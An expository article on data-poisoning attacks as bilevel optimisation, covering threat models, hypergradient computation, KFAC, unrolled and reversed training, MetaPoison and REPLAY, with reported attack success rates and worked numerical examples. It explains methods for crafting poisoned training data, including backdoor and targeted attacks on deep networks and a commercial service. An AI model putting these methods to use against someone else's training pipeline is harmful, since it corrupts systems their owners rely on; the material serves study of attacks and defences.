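# Attacks on learning algorithms as bilevel optimisation problems, and single-loop stochastic gradient methods for solving them

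## How an attack on a learner becomes two nested problems

In data poisoning, an attacker alters some of a machine learning system's training data to change how the trained system behaves. The system's owner trains on the altered data as usual and gets different parameters, which are the numbers that training sets, such as the weights of a neural network. The attacker affects these parameters only through the data. To find the most useful change, they must work out beforehand which parameters training would produce for each possible change. Training is itself an optimisation problem, so the attacker's problem is a bilevel program, an optimisation problem that contains another one.

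Poisoning is a case of bilevel optimisation, so general methods for bilevel problems apply to it. The obvious method is to train the model fully, adjust the data slightly, and repeat, but this is slow. Newer "single-loop" methods alternate one small training step with one small step on the data. Whether they work depends on the properties of the training problem and the attacker's problem.

### The learner, the attacker and the template

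Here, a learner is a rule that takes in data and returns parameters. Most learners choose the parameters by minimising a training loss, which measures how badly the parameters fit the data. Let x be the part of the data that the attacker controls, y the parameters and g(x, y) the training loss, which also depends on the untouched data. Training returns y*(x), the y that minimises g(x, y) for the given x.

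Security researchers describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and call the combination a threat model. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022), a survey of more than 100 papers on poisoning, distinguishes three goals. An indiscriminate attack lowers the model's overall accuracy. A targeted attack changes the output only on chosen inputs. A backdoor attack plants a pattern, the trigger, that changes the output on any input containing it. *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) keeps these goals and also sorts attacks by whether the attacker alters labels, inputs or both.

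The attacker's knowledge ranges from "white-box", where they know the training data, the model and the training procedure, to settings where they know little and train a stand-in model on similar data, hoping that an attack on it will also work on the real model. The white-box case is often unrealistic, but it gives defenders a worst case. The attacker's capability is mostly a budget for changing the training data. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) describes the usual assumption that the attacker controls a fraction of the data. In their table of attacks, Cinà and colleagues count up to 10% of the training set as a small fraction and up to 30% as a medium one. The budget may also limit how much each example can change, for instance so little that a person checking the image would still agree with its label.

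All of this fits into one line of mathematics:

minimise f(x, y*(x)) over x in X, where y*(x) minimises g(x, y) over y.

The objective f represents the attacker's goal. The budget is represented by X, the set of allowed changes, or by a penalty term in f. An attacker who knows enough about the learner can write down its real training objective g, and otherwise has to substitute a guess. Choosing x is the outer problem and training is the inner one. We write l(x) = f(x, y*(x)) for the attacker's objective once training has responded to x.

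### A running example

The smallest example with all the parts has one number on each side. A learner estimates a quantity y from two data points. One is clean and has the value 1. The attacker controls the other, x, whose honest value is also 1. The learner minimises squared error:

g(x, y) = ½(y − 1)² + ½(y − x)².

The derivative in y is 2y − 1 − x, and setting it to zero gives the average of the two points, y*(x) = (1 + x)/2. The attacker wants the estimate to be 3 and pays for moving x away from 1:

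f(x, y) = ½(y − 3)² + ⅛(x − 1)².

Substituting (1 + x)/2 for y gives a function of x alone, l(x) = ⅛(x − 5)² + ⅛(x − 1)². It is smallest at x = 3, halfway between 1 and 5, where the learner returns y = 2. The attacker therefore moves the estimate only halfway from 1 to 3, because increasing x further would raise the second term by more than it lowered the first. The best attack reduces the objective from 2 to 1. Suppose the attacker must keep x in [0, 2], for example because the learner's owner discards larger values. Then l is still decreasing at the upper boundary, so the best choice is x = 2, which gives y = 1.5 and an objective of 1.25.

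The nesting matters even in this example. Minimising f over x and y together, as though the attacker could set both, gives x = 1 and y = 3 at zero cost. This is impossible, because a learner that sees two 1s returns 1. If the attacker instead treats y as fixed while choosing x, only the cost term depends on x, so x stays at 1. Changing x benefits the attacker only through its effect on y*(x). The gradient that includes this effect is called the hypergradient, and computing it is the main computational burden in these problems.

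### From Stackelberg's leader to poisoned training sets

Grazzi, Pontil and colleagues, in their review *Bilevel Learning*, trace the two-level structure to Heinrich von Stackelberg's habilitation thesis of 1934. In a Stackelberg game, a leader moves first and a follower sees the move and makes its own best reply. The leader chooses its move with that reply in mind. The idea interested mainly economists until 1973, when Bracken and McGill brought it into mathematical optimisation, with military applications. Grazzi and colleagues credit Kristin Bennett and her co-authors with first making the link to machine learning explicit, in papers from 2006 to 2010. Those papers were mostly about tuning a learner's settings, a problem with the same nested form as an attack but no attacker.

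In poisoning, the attacker leads and the learner follows, training on the poisoned data as it would on any other. The roles are reversed in adversarial training, a defence in which the learner leads and trains against the worst perturbation the attacker could choose in response.

Poisoning reached this form in two steps, the first of which was an attack on the support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier that separates two classes by a boundary with as wide a margin as possible. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) describe an attacker who adds one point with a fixed label to the training set. The attacker chooses the point's position to maximise the retrained SVM's hinge loss (a penalty on points that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too near it) on a separate validation set. They assume that the attacker knows the algorithm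 and the training data. They call the second assumption generally unrealistic, but point out that the attacker could use a similar data set instead.

The attacker starts by copying a point from one class and flipping its label. At each iteration, the attacker retrains the SVM with the point included, computes which direction of movement would raise the validation loss fastest, and moves the point a short step that way. The attacker stops when the loss hardly changes. The method works because the SVM's solution varies smoothly with the point's position, as long as no training example switches between lying on the margin, inside it and safely beyond it. This smoothness lets the attacker predict how moving the point will shift the boundary.

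Biggio and colleagues tried this on pairs of handwritten digits (7 against 1, 9 against 8, 4 against 0) with 100 training images per experiment. In the runs they show, one added image raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. Each run begins with an ordinary mislabelled image, so any further rise in error is due to the optimisation. The changes to the image are also interpretable. For example, the lower stroke of a 7 straightens until the digit looks like a 1. The runs establish that one optimised image can do far more damage than an ordinary mislabelled one, but they were examples on a tiny training set, and when the experiment was repeated with more poison points, the results varied a good deal from run to run.

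Three years later, Mei and Zhu (2015) gave a general template in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*. The learner can be any algorithm that minimises an objective, possibly under constraints, and the attacker's objective has two terms. "Risk" measures how far the learned model is from what the attacker wants, and "effort" measures how much the attacker has changed the data. The attacker must choose from a set of allowed data sets, which imposes hard limits such as at most B altered items. Mei and Zhu called this a bilevel optimisation problem. The running example has the same form, with ½(y − 3)² as the risk and ⅛(x − 1)² as the effort.

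Their experiments compare optimised attacks with cruder ones that reach the same goal. In one, the attacker wanted an SVM trained on 1,600 wines to predict quality from alcohol content alone. The optimised attack required an effort of 370, against 515 for a baseline that moved each data point separately to fit the target model. In another, the attacker wanted a spam filter to ignore the word "credit", and the corresponding efforts were 232 and 390.

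Their third experiment is the most instructive because the best attack has an exact formula. The data are the yearly counts of frozen days on Lake Mendota in Wisconsin from 1900 to 2000, and a fitted straight line slopes downwards by 0.1 days a year. The attacker may alter the counts and wants to make the line flat with as little effort as possible. If effort is the sum of squared changes, the best attack shifts every point a little, as if the whole record had pivoted. If effort is the sum of absolute changes, the best attack makes a large change to a single point at the end of the record. Only the measure of effort differs between the two cases. Mei and Zhu conclude from the second case that, as a defence, a human checker should look at the extreme points first.

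### Filling in the template for different aims

In an indiscriminate attack, x is a small set of poison points and the attacker wants a high loss on clean validation data, so f is minus that loss. Cinà and colleagues write this as a max-min problem, where the outer level maximises the validation loss and the inner level minimises the training loss. They remark that the two levels conflict, since both losses concern data from the same distribution. The two objectives aren't exact opposites, because the attacker evaluates the model on clean data and the learner trains on a mixture of clean and poisoned data.

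In a targeted attack, the outer problem becomes a minimisation like the inner one, so the bilevel problem is min-min. The attacker gives each target input the label they want the model to predict, then minimises the loss on those inputs plus the loss on ordinary validation data. The second term keeps the model accurate on other inputs, so that the attack is harder to notice. Backdoor attacks have the same form, with the trigger added to the target inputs.

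Another attack makes data useless for training. This is again a max-min problem, but with a different budget and therefore a different X. The attacker may alter most or all of the training examples, but only slightly and without changing their labels, so that anyone who trains on them gets a poor model. Cinà and colleagues describe two such attacks on deep networks and call the setting very demanding, because an attacker who slips data into a crowd-sourced collection rarely controls a large share of it. The assumption is much more realistic for a data owner who wants to make their own released data useless for other people's training.

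| Aim | What x is | What the attacker optimises | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower accuracy in general | A small share of the points, often with their labels | Raises the loss on clean data | Max-min |
| Change the output on chosen inputs | A small share of the points | Lowers the loss on those inputs under the attacker's labels, plus the loss on clean data | Min-min |
| Make a data set useless for training | A slight change to most or all inputs, labels kept | Raises the loss on clean data | Max-min |
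| Reach a particular model | Values in the training set, at a cost | Lowers the distance to that model, plus effort | Min-min |

The last row covers the running example and most of Mei and Zhu's cases. *Some Submodular Data-Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learners*, a report from the same year (Mei and Zhu, 2015), calls these attacks "attractive". In a "repulsive" attack, the attacker has no target model and pushes the learner as far as possible from the model it would have learned on clean data, which is a max-min problem. Attacks on reinforcement learners, which learn from rewards instead of labelled examples, also fit the template, with the rewards or the environment in place of x.

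### When training does not return the minimiser

In the template, y*(x) is the exact minimiser of g. A real training run stops before reaching it, at a point that depends on the initial parameters and the order of the training data, both usually set by a random seed.

In the running example, suppose the learner starts at y = 0 and takes gradient steps on g of size ¼, each of which halves the distance to the minimiser. With x = 3 the minimiser is 2, and the first three steps take the learner to 1, 1.5 and 1.75. If it stops early, after two steps, it returns 1.5. An attacker who planned for 2 has then also chosen a slightly wrong x, because the best choice against a learner that always stops after two steps is x = 3.16, which leaves the learner at 1.56. The error is harmless here, but with a neural network the gap between the minimiser and the actual output can be large, and the attacker generally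 can't know it in advance.

One remedy is to put the training procedure into the template, so that the outer problem depends on y after T steps instead of on y*(x). Grazzi and colleagues describe this "unrolled" formulation, which is closer to what the software does. Another remedy, which Cinà and colleagues report is used in the attack MetaPoison, is to optimise the poison against a group of networks that differ in their starting weights and length of training, in the hope that poison effective against all of them will also work on the victim's network.

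A separate difficulty arises when g has several minimisers, because the trained model is then not unique. Suppose the learner in the running example has two parameters, y₁ and y₂, and its estimate is their sum. Training fixes the sum at (1 + x)/2 but not the individual values. If the attacker wants y₁ to be 3 and doesn't care about y₂, with the same penalty for moving x, the best choice of x depends on how training divides the sum.

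On the optimistic reading, the learner picks the minimiser that the attacker likes best. The attacker then leaves the data alone, because y₁ = 3 and y₂ = −2 already fit two 1s perfectly and make the objective zero. On the pessimistic reading, the learner picks the minimiser that the attacker likes least. Since y₁ can be anything, the attacker's loss has no upper limit and no choice of x helps. A learner that runs gradient descent follows neither rule, and the minimiser it reaches depends on where it starts. If it starts from y₁ = y₂ = 0, both parameters move equally and end at (1 + x)/4. The best attack is then x = 3, which gives y₁ = 1 and an objective of 2.5. If y₁ instead starts two units above y₂, that gap remains throughout, and y₁ ends 1 higher than it would from the equal start with the same x.

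The same holds for linear regression with more parameters than data points. Grazzi and colleagues note that infinitely many solutions fit the data perfectly, and that stochastic gradient descent (gradient steps computed on random samples of the data) converges to the one with the smallest norm if it starts from zero. Deep networks also have many minimisers. Swapping two neurons, for example, changes the parameters but not the predictions, so an attacker who cares about predictions is indifferent between the two versions. Other minimisers give models that behave differently, so the choice of reading matters.

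Papers differ on whether to use the optimistic or the pessimistic form. Mei and Zhu minimise jointly over the data and the learned model, which is the optimistic form. Grazzi and colleagues present poisoning as the standard example of the pessimistic form, where the attacker wants a guarantee even if training produces the model that the attack harms least. They write this as a maximum over x of a minimum over the set of trained models. This differs from the "max-min" in the table above, where the inner minimum is training itself. If g has exactly one minimiser for every x, the optimistic and pessimistic forms coincide. Adding a penalty on large parameters to g is often enough to ensure this. In the two-parameter example, adding any positive multiple of y₁² + y₂² to g forces y₁ and y₂ to be equal.

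### Why easy training does not make an easy attack

Convex problems are the tractable ones in optimisation, because every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum. A method that keeps descending therefore reaches the lowest value, if there is one. Training an SVM or a logistic regression is a convex problem, but attacking such a learner generally is not. Biggio and colleagues observe that the validation loss is a non-convex function of the position of their single poison point, so they claim only to find good local maxima.

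Grazzi and colleagues give an example with no other complications, in which f(x, y) = y and g(x, y) = (y − (x³ − x))². For each x, the training problem is a parabola in y with its minimum at y = x³ − x. The attacker's objective is therefore l(x) = x³ − x, which has a local minimum near x = 0.58, where l is about −0.38. With x confined to [−2, 2], the global minimum is at x = −2, where l is −6. An attacker who starts at x = 1 and moves downhill ends up in the local minimum. Convexity in y does not restrict how the parabola's minimum, which the attacker has to follow, moves as x changes.

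The same construction explains the hardness result. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for all its instances would also give fast methods for a very large class of problems, including many scheduling and routing puzzles that nobody has found a fast way to solve. We can replace x³ − x with any quadratic function p of many variables, each between 0 and 1. Training still means minimising a parabola, with the obvious answer y = p(x), but the attacker now has to minimise an arbitrary quadratic over a box, which is NP-hard. Mei and Zhu state without proof that bilevel problems are NP-hard in general, and Zhu (2015) says the same in the lecture slides *Machine Teaching* about picking the smallest training set that yields a given model.

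No real learner has an arbitrary quadratic hidden in its loss, so the construction reveals little about any particular attack. Some realistic attacks are hard instead because the attacker must choose a subset. Cinà and colleagues report that finding the best set of labels to flip is NP-hard. In their report on submodular attacks, Mei and Zhu consider the nearest-neighbour classifier, which just stores the data and copies the label of the closest stored point. Even for this learner, choosing which points to add from a pool, within a budget, is NP-hard. They show that a greedy choice achieves at least 1 − 1/√e, or about 39%, of the best possible effect. A problem that is hard in general can still have many easy cases. Mei and Zhu report that one of their attacks on SVMs is convex, and the running example is clearly convex too.

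The problem becomes considerably harder when the inner problem is unrestricted. Bolte, Lê and colleagues (2024), in *Geometric and computational hardness of bilevel programming*, show that when f and g are polynomials and the variables lie in a box, the decision version is hard for a class one level above NP. For a problem in NP, we can check a proposed solution quickly. That may not be possible here, because checking a proposed pair of x and y means proving that no other y has a lower training loss, which is already hard for a general polynomial g.

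The objective can also jump. Let y lie in [−1, 1] and let g(x, y) = xy. Training returns y = 1 when x is negative and y = −1 when x is positive, so the objective of an attacker with f = y drops from 1 to −1 as x increases through zero. At zero, every y is a minimiser and the objective has no gradient. Bolte and colleagues conclude that the inner problem needs some regularity. The usual choice is strong convexity, which keeps the curvature of g in y above some positive constant. Together with enough smoothness in f and g, it guarantees a single minimiser that moves smoothly with x, and hence a gradient of l at every x. It doesn't remove the false valleys, as the cubic example shows, so a method that follows this gradient can in general aim only for a point where the gradient is zero.

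## Why the exact gradient of the attacker's objective is expensive

To reduce l(x) by gradient descent, an attacker needs to know how the trained parameters respond to each possible change in the data. They could change one entry of x slightly, retrain, measure the change in f, and repeat this for every entry. But a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 entries, so one gradient for one poisoned image would take more than 3,000 training runs. Calculus gives the same information from a single trained model, but it requires solving a system of linear equations with as many unknowns as the model has parameters.

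### Differentiating the condition for a minimum

At the end of training, the training loss has zero slope in every parameter:

∇_y g(x, y*(x)) = 0.

This holds for every x, so the left side stays at zero as x changes. A change in x affects it in two ways. It alters the slope directly, and it moves the minimiser, which alters the slope through the curvature of g. The two effects must cancel. Write C for the matrix of mixed second derivatives of g, with a row for each entry of x and a column for each parameter, and H for the matrix of second derivatives in y alone, known as the Hessian. Then

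Cᵀ + H J = 0, and so J = −H⁻¹Cᵀ,

where J contains the derivatives of the trained parameters y*(x) with respect to x. The implicit function theorem justifies this step if g is twice continuously differentiable and H has an inverse at the minimum. Strong convexity guarantees the inverse.

The chain rule now gives the hypergradient:

∇l(x) = a − C H⁻¹ b.

Here a is the gradient of f with respect to x with the parameters held fixed, and b is the gradient of f with respect to y. We evaluate all four terms at y = y*(x).

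In the running example at x = 1, the learner returns y = 1. The penalty for moving x has zero slope there, so a = 0. The slope of the training loss in y is 2y − 1 − x, so C = −1 and H = 2. The slope of the attacker's objective in y is y − 3, so b = −2. The formula gives 0 − (−1)(½)(−2) = −1, all of it from the second term, which accounts for how training responds to x. This matches the derivative of l(x) = ⅛(x − 5)² + ⅛(x − 1)² at x = 1.

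H measures the curvature of the rest of the training loss, and its inverse converts the gradient from the poisoned data into a shift in the minimiser. The same gradient causes a larger shift in directions where the loss curves gently. These flat directions can therefore matter most to an attacker, and they are also where the approximations below are least accurate.

### Training to the end, and solving a system as large as the model

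The formula applies at y*(x), so the attacker has to train the model to convergence before using it, and again after every change to x. Stopping early gives a wrong answer. Suppose the learner in the running example starts at y = 0 and takes two gradient steps of size ¼, which bring it to 0.75. Then b is −2.25 and the formula gives −1.125 instead of −1. The formula's value at the current parameters, instead of the trained ones, is a surrogate gradient. *Efficient Bilevel Optimization with KFAC-Based Hypergradients* (Liao, Dangel and Yu, 2026) points out that people usually compute only the surrogate for neural networks, because training to the exact minimum takes too much computation.

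The second difficulty is inverting the Hessian H. For a model with d parameters, H has d² entries, and a direct solver takes time proportional to d³. A model with a million parameters is small by current standards, but its Hessian would fill four terabytes at four bytes per entry, and inverting it would take on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. The attacker would have to do this at every outer step.

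*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization*, by Muñoz-González, Biggio and colleagues, describes two rearrangements that avoid the heaviest computation. The first is to multiply from the right. The attacker needs only the product H⁻¹b, not J, so they can solve the single system Hv = b for v and then compute a − Cv. In the running example, 2v = −2 gives v = −1, and 0 − (−1)(−1) = −1, as before.

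The second is never to write H down. Iterative solvers only need the product of H with a given vector z, and two gradients are enough to approximate it:

Hz ≈ [∇_y g(x, y + hz) − ∇_y g(x, y)] / h, for a small number h.

The same trick works for C. Automatic differentiation, which computes gradients for neural networks, can also compute these products without the approximation, using about as much computation as a gradient. The remaining difficulty is the number of products needed to find v.

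### Approximate solutions and their errors

A two-parameter model shows how the usual approximations go wrong. Suppose the training loss has curvature 2 in the first parameter and 0.02 in the second, with no interaction between them, and let b = (1, 1). The exact solution of Hv = b is then v = (0.5, 50).

The conjugate gradient method solves Hv = b by minimising ½vᵀHv − bᵀv, which has the same solution provided that H has only positive curvature. The method starts at v = 0 and moves along b until the quadratic stops falling. It then picks each new direction so that moving along it preserves the minimisation along the earlier ones. Each step requires one product with H. In exact arithmetic, the method finishes after at most d steps, so with one parameter, as in the running example, a single step gives the exact answer. With the two-parameter model, the first step reaches about (0.99, 0.99),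 which is far off in the second entry, and the second step reaches the exact answer, (0.5, 50). With millions of parameters, people stop before d steps, and the error after a fixed number of steps depends on the condition number, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest.

The Neumann series replaces the inverse by a sum:

H⁻¹ = η [I + (I − ηH) + (I − ηH)² + …].

Here I is the identity matrix and η is a step size, which must be less than 2 divided by the largest curvature. In the running example with η = 0.25, the bracket I − ηH is 0.5, and the series for the inverse is 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + …, which sums to ½. The hypergradient is −0.5 after one term, −0.75 after two and −0.875 after three, while the exact value is −1. In a direction with curvature h, cutting the series off after K terms leaves a fraction (1 − ηh)ᴷ missing, which falls slowly if h is small. In the two-parameter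 model, three terms give v ≈ (0.44, 0.75), and the second entry takes about 460 terms to come within 10% of its true value of 50. Some stochastic methods cut the series at a random point instead of a fixed one.

The crudest approximation sets H equal to the identity, so v = b and the method needs no products with H. In the running example it gives −2, twice the true hypergradient. An error in length alone would do little harm, because the attacker can compensate by taking smaller steps. But in the two-parameter model the approximation gives v = (1, 1), which points in a very different direction from (0.5, 50). Liao and colleagues note that several popular methods make this approximation, including DARTS, which searches for network architectures, and SAMA, which they use as a baseline for large models.

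### Kronecker-factored curvature

Liao and colleagues directly invert a simplified version of H instead of iterating with the true H. James Martens and Roger Grosse introduced this simplification, Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC), in 2015 to speed up the training of neural networks. It has three parts.

KFAC first replaces the Hessian with the generalised Gauss-Newton matrix, which omits the terms that come from the network's second derivatives. For common losses this matrix has no negative curvature, whereas the Hessian of a neural network often has some. KFAC then ignores all interactions between layers, so each layer's block of curvature can be inverted separately.

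The last part makes each block easier to invert. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has 10¹² entries. The true block is the average, over the training examples i, of the Kronecker products Sᵢ ⊗ Uᵢ. (The Kronecker product of two matrices replaces each entry of the first by that entry times the whole second matrix.) Uᵢ is the outer product of the layer's input vector with itself, and Sᵢ describes how the loss curves in the layer's outputs. KFAC averages the Sᵢ and the Uᵢ separately and approximates the block by S ⊗ U, the Kronecker product of the two averages. The inverse of a Kronecker product is the Kronecker product of the inverses, so the attacker only has to invert two 1,000 by 1,000 matrices. The solution is S⁻¹VU⁻¹, where V is b arranged in the shape of the layer's weights.

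Damping adds a small multiple of the identity to each factor, which keeps the inverses from becoming too large in flat directions. To estimate S with little computation, Liao and colleagues sample a label from the model's predictions and run one extra backward pass. A variant that needs even less computation reuses the gradients from the actual labels.

An experiment compared KFAC with the iterative methods on linear regression, where the exact inverse is available. The inputs and targets were random Gaussian numbers. There were always 100 data points, while the number of parameters rose from 10 to 500. The errors below are relative errors in the inverse of H, after slight damping and the rescaling that suits each method best.

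| Approximation | 10 parameters | 100 parameters | 500 parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.49 |
| Neumann series, 3 terms | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.80 |
| Neumann series, 50 terms | 0.0001 | 0.0056 | 0.14 |
| Conjugate gradient, 3 steps | 0.0011 | 0.075 | 0.30 |
| Conjugate gradient, 10 steps | 0.0006 | 0.0009 | 0.078 |
| KFAC | 0.0076 | 0.0076 | 0.0076 |

With 10 parameters, the longer iterative runs are far more accurate than KFAC. With 500 parameters and only 100 data points, at least 400 directions have no curvature apart from the damping, and every iterative method becomes less accurate. Using three Neumann terms is then less accurate than using the identity.

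The KFAC row needs more caution. For a linear model with squared error, the curvature in the output is the same for every example, so averaging the two factors separately changes nothing, and KFAC equals the Hessian by construction. The test is good evidence that a fixed number of iterations fails on badly conditioned problems, but it doesn't show how well KFAC approximates the curvature of a neural network, where each of KFAC's three simplifications introduces error.

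Their experiments with BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, are more informative on that point. The task was data hypercleaning, which has the same nested form as poisoning but a benign aim. The outer problem chooses a weight for each training example so that mislabelled ones count for less. On one text-classification data set, with only the last layer of BERT trainable, accuracy was 77.6% with KFAC, 75.6% with three steps of conjugate gradient, 70.7% with ten Neumann terms and 62.9% with SAMA. Ordinary training on the noisy labels gave 60.1%.

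With all twelve layers trainable, the accuracies on the same data set fell to 63.7%, 62.8%, 61.5% and 59.8%, and the gap between the first two was smaller than the variation between runs. KFAC still led conjugate gradient by 2.5 points on another of the three data sets. Its clearer advantage at full size was speed. On the first data set it took about 2,000 seconds, against 4,600 for conjugate gradient and 8,700 for ten Neumann terms, though SAMA took only 1,000. Liao and colleagues also used KFAC to make an existing poisoning attack faster and stronger.

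All these methods still use the formula a − CH⁻¹b, which assumes that training ends at a minimum and that H is invertible there. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, object that large networks don't reliably satisfy either condition, so the formula is not guaranteed to be correct for them. They add that it can only handle quantities that appear in the training loss, which excludes the learning rate, for example. Only the first limit affects an attacker who changes training data, because the data are part of the loss.

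### Differentiating the training run

Unrolling, which replaces y*(x) by the parameters y_T after T training steps, avoids the assumption. With gradient steps of the form

yₜ₊₁ = yₜ − η ∇_y g(x, yₜ),

y_T is an explicit, if very long, function of x. The chain rule applies to it step by step, whether or not training has reached a minimum.

The efficient way to apply it runs backwards from the last step. The attacker keeps two vectors. One, p, is the derivative of the final objective with respect to the parameters at the current step, and it starts at b. The other, q, accumulates the gradient in x, and it starts at a. For t = T − 1, T − 2 and so on down to 0, the attacker updates

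q ← q − η Cₜ p, and then p ← p − η Hₜ p,

where Cₜ and Hₜ are the second derivatives of g at yₜ. At the end, q is the gradient of f(x, y_T).

In the running example at x = 1 with η = ¼, a run that starts at the minimiser y = 1 has p = −2 and q = 0 initially. The first update makes q = −0.5 and p = −1, the second q = −0.75 and p = −0.5, and the third q = −0.875. These values of q are the partial sums of the Neumann series. The parameters don't move when a run starts at the minimum, so every Hₜ is the same and the recursion adds up the same terms as the series. Liao and colleagues prove that unrolling an infinite run that stays at the minimum gives exactly the implicit formula, if the gradient steps shrink distances.

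A short unrolled run therefore has the same bias as a short Neumann series. It misses a fraction (1 − ηh)ᵀ of the response in a direction with curvature h, and this fraction is largest in flat directions. If the run starts away from the optimum, its final parameters are also inaccurate. For example, three steps from y = 0 end at 0.875 and give a gradient of −0.93. This gradient is exact for a learner that stops after three steps, but only approximate for one that trains to convergence. To save computation, an attacker may also train for a long time and differentiate only the last few steps, treating the parameters before them as fixed. The gradient then omits the poisoned data's effect on the earlier steps.

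The obstacle to unrolling a full run is memory. The recursion uses the parameters in reverse order, from y_T to y₀, but training produces them in forward order, so the attacker has to store them all. For a model with 100 million parameters, one copy takes 400 megabytes, and a run of 10,000 steps would take four terabytes. An optimiser such as Adam triples this because it also keeps two running averages for every parameter. These figures assume that the attacker stores only the state after each step. Engstrom and colleagues note that software that records every intermediate operation would need terabytes even to differentiate through training on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits.

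### Running training in reverse

Back-gradient optimisation avoids the memory problem by recomputing the earlier parameters instead of storing them. Justin Domke, and later Dougal Maclaurin and colleagues, developed it for tuning a learner's settings. Muñoz-González and colleagues applied it to poisoning in 2017. Earlier gradient-based attacks had used the implicit formula and worked only on learners with a convex training loss. Their attack requires only that the learner be trained by smooth gradient steps, so it also applies to neural networks.

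The attacker trains the model for T steps and keeps only the final parameters, so memory no longer grows with T. The backward pass then undoes each step by adding back a gradient, and updates p and q along the way. This reversal is inexact because the algorithm computes the gradient at the later parameters, whereas the forward step used the earlier ones. In the running example with x = 3, training moves from 1.5 to 1.75, but adding back the gradient at 1.75 gives 1.625 rather than 1.5.

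A more careful inversion still suffers from rounding error. Each forward step in this example halves the distance to the minimum, so each backward step doubles any rounding error, and after about 50 backward steps none of the 16 or so digits that a computer keeps are correct. Muñoz-González and colleagues count gradient descent with a fixed step size among the procedures that an attacker can trace back exactly. Engstrom and colleagues instead classify gradient descent without momentum as non-reversible, and warn of precision problems even for methods that are reversible in principle. The example supports the second view, at least for long runs. For the short runs of the 2017 experiments, the approximation was evidently good enough to find damaging poison.

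Those experiments covered three learners: logistic regression, an older linear classifier called Adaline, and a neural network with one hidden layer of ten neurons. The attacker unrolled 100 steps for logistic regression, 80 for Adaline and 200 for the neural network. The data were spam emails and ransomware samples, with 100 training examples in each of ten random splits. Each poison point began as a copy of a training point with its label flipped, and the attacker optimised one point at a time. On the spam data, poison that made up 15% of the training set raised the linear classifiers' error to as much as 30% and the neural network's to 25%.

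Muñoz-González and colleagues also attacked a logistic regression classifier on the ten MNIST digits, using 1,000 training images and 60 unrolled steps. Poisoning less than 6% of the training data almost doubled the overall error and did much more harm than the same number of random label flips. In a variant, the attacker tried to make the classifier mistake 8s for 3s. Poisoning less than 4% of the data raised the error on 8s from about 20% to 50% and hardly affected the other digits.

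The results are good evidence that a truncated, slightly inaccurate gradient can guide an attack on a small model. They are weaker evidence for large models, because the training sets were tiny and Huang and co-authors later wrote that the method does not work on deep networks.

### Two steps and many networks

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) unrolls only two training steps. The attacker wants a trained network to give one chosen image a wrong label, such as "dog" for a particular bird. The attacker may make small changes to the colours and pixels of some training images, but not to their labels. The victim trains a deep network from scratch, with random initial weights that the attacker can't know.

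The attack keeps 24 networks at different stages of training. At each outer step, every network takes two trial training steps on the poisoned data, and the attacker computes a loss that measures how strongly the network then favours the wrong label for the target image. The attacker averages this loss over the networks, differentiates it back through the two steps, and updates the poison. Each network then trains for one more pass through the data, and any network that finishes training restarts from new random weights. The poison is ready after 60 outer steps. Huang and colleagues report that this takes 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison image, or about six hours on a graphics processor for 500 images.

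Huang and colleagues defend the two-step horizon for three reasons. First, a theorem by Shaban and colleagues shows that, under mild conditions, the error of a truncated gradient falls exponentially with the number of steps. Second, numerical errors accumulate with every additional backward step. Third, an accurate gradient for one network fits the poison too closely to that network. The first reason only weakly supports so short a horizon, because an error that falls exponentially can still be large after two steps. In the running example, two steps miss a quarter of the response, and in flatter directions they miss nearly all of it. The third reason is stronger. Huang and colleagues found that poison made with a single network failed to steer freshly initialised ones, so a more accurate gradient for that one network would have gained them little.

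They tested the attack by training new networks on poisoned versions of CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small colour training images in ten classes. They trained six networks for each of ten target images and counted a success only if the network gave the target the label that the attacker wanted. With 1% of the training images poisoned, the success rate was between 40% and 90%, depending on the architecture and the pair of classes. For ResNet-20, a standard deep network, it was 72% when the targets were birds and the poisoned images were dogs. Overall accuracy hardly changed. They also uploaded poisoned data to a commercial Google service that hides its training procedure, where poisoning 0.5% of the data succeeded more than 15% of the time.

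So a strongly biased gradient, averaged over many networks, is enough to change the predicted label of one image. This doesn't show that the poison is close to optimal, or that such a biased gradient would work for a harder aim, such as lowering accuracy on all images.

### Exact gradients by repeating parts of training

Engstrom and colleagues return to the full training run and compute its gradient exactly. Their algorithm, REPLAY, requires the attacker to fix every source of randomness, including the order of the data, so that a computer can repeat the run precisely. REPLAY can then recover any state missing from memory by training forward again from an earlier saved one, which avoids the errors of running training in reverse.

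REPLAY divides the training run into k stretches and saves only the state at the start of each. It then trains through the last stretch again from its saved state, dividing it into k shorter stretches in the same way. When a stretch is down to k consecutive states, all of them fit in memory, and the backward recursion can pass through them. REPLAY then deletes them and moves back to the stretch before. For a run of T steps, this takes memory for about k logₖ T states and the equivalent of 1 + logₖ T training runs.

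The choice of k trades memory against computation. For a run of 1,024 steps, storing every state means keeping 1,024 of them. The formulas give 64 states and three training runs with k = 32, and 20 states and eleven runs with k = 2. Recomputing instead of storing is an old idea in computer science, but Engstrom and colleagues believe they are the first to apply this version to gradients through training. They have used it on models with up to two billion parameters.

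Differentiating a training step requires a backward pass through a backward pass, which takes two to three times the operations of an ordinary one. It also currently requires more precise arithmetic than large-scale training normally uses, and no equivalent exists for the specialised software that makes ordinary training fast. The resulting gradient is exact only for one set of initial weights and one order of the data, and the victim's run will differ in both.

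### When the exact gradient is useless

With REPLAY working, Engstrom and colleagues found that the exact gradients of ordinary training routines were often infinite, and generally no help in optimisation.

The backward recursion suggests how infinities can arise. Each step multiplies p by I − ηHₜ. In the running example this factor is ½, so the influence of early steps fades. In directions of negative curvature, which are common in neural networks, the factor exceeds 1. A factor of only 1.1 over 1,000 steps multiplies p by about 2.5 × 10⁴¹. This is more than the usual 32-bit number format can hold, so the computer records infinity.

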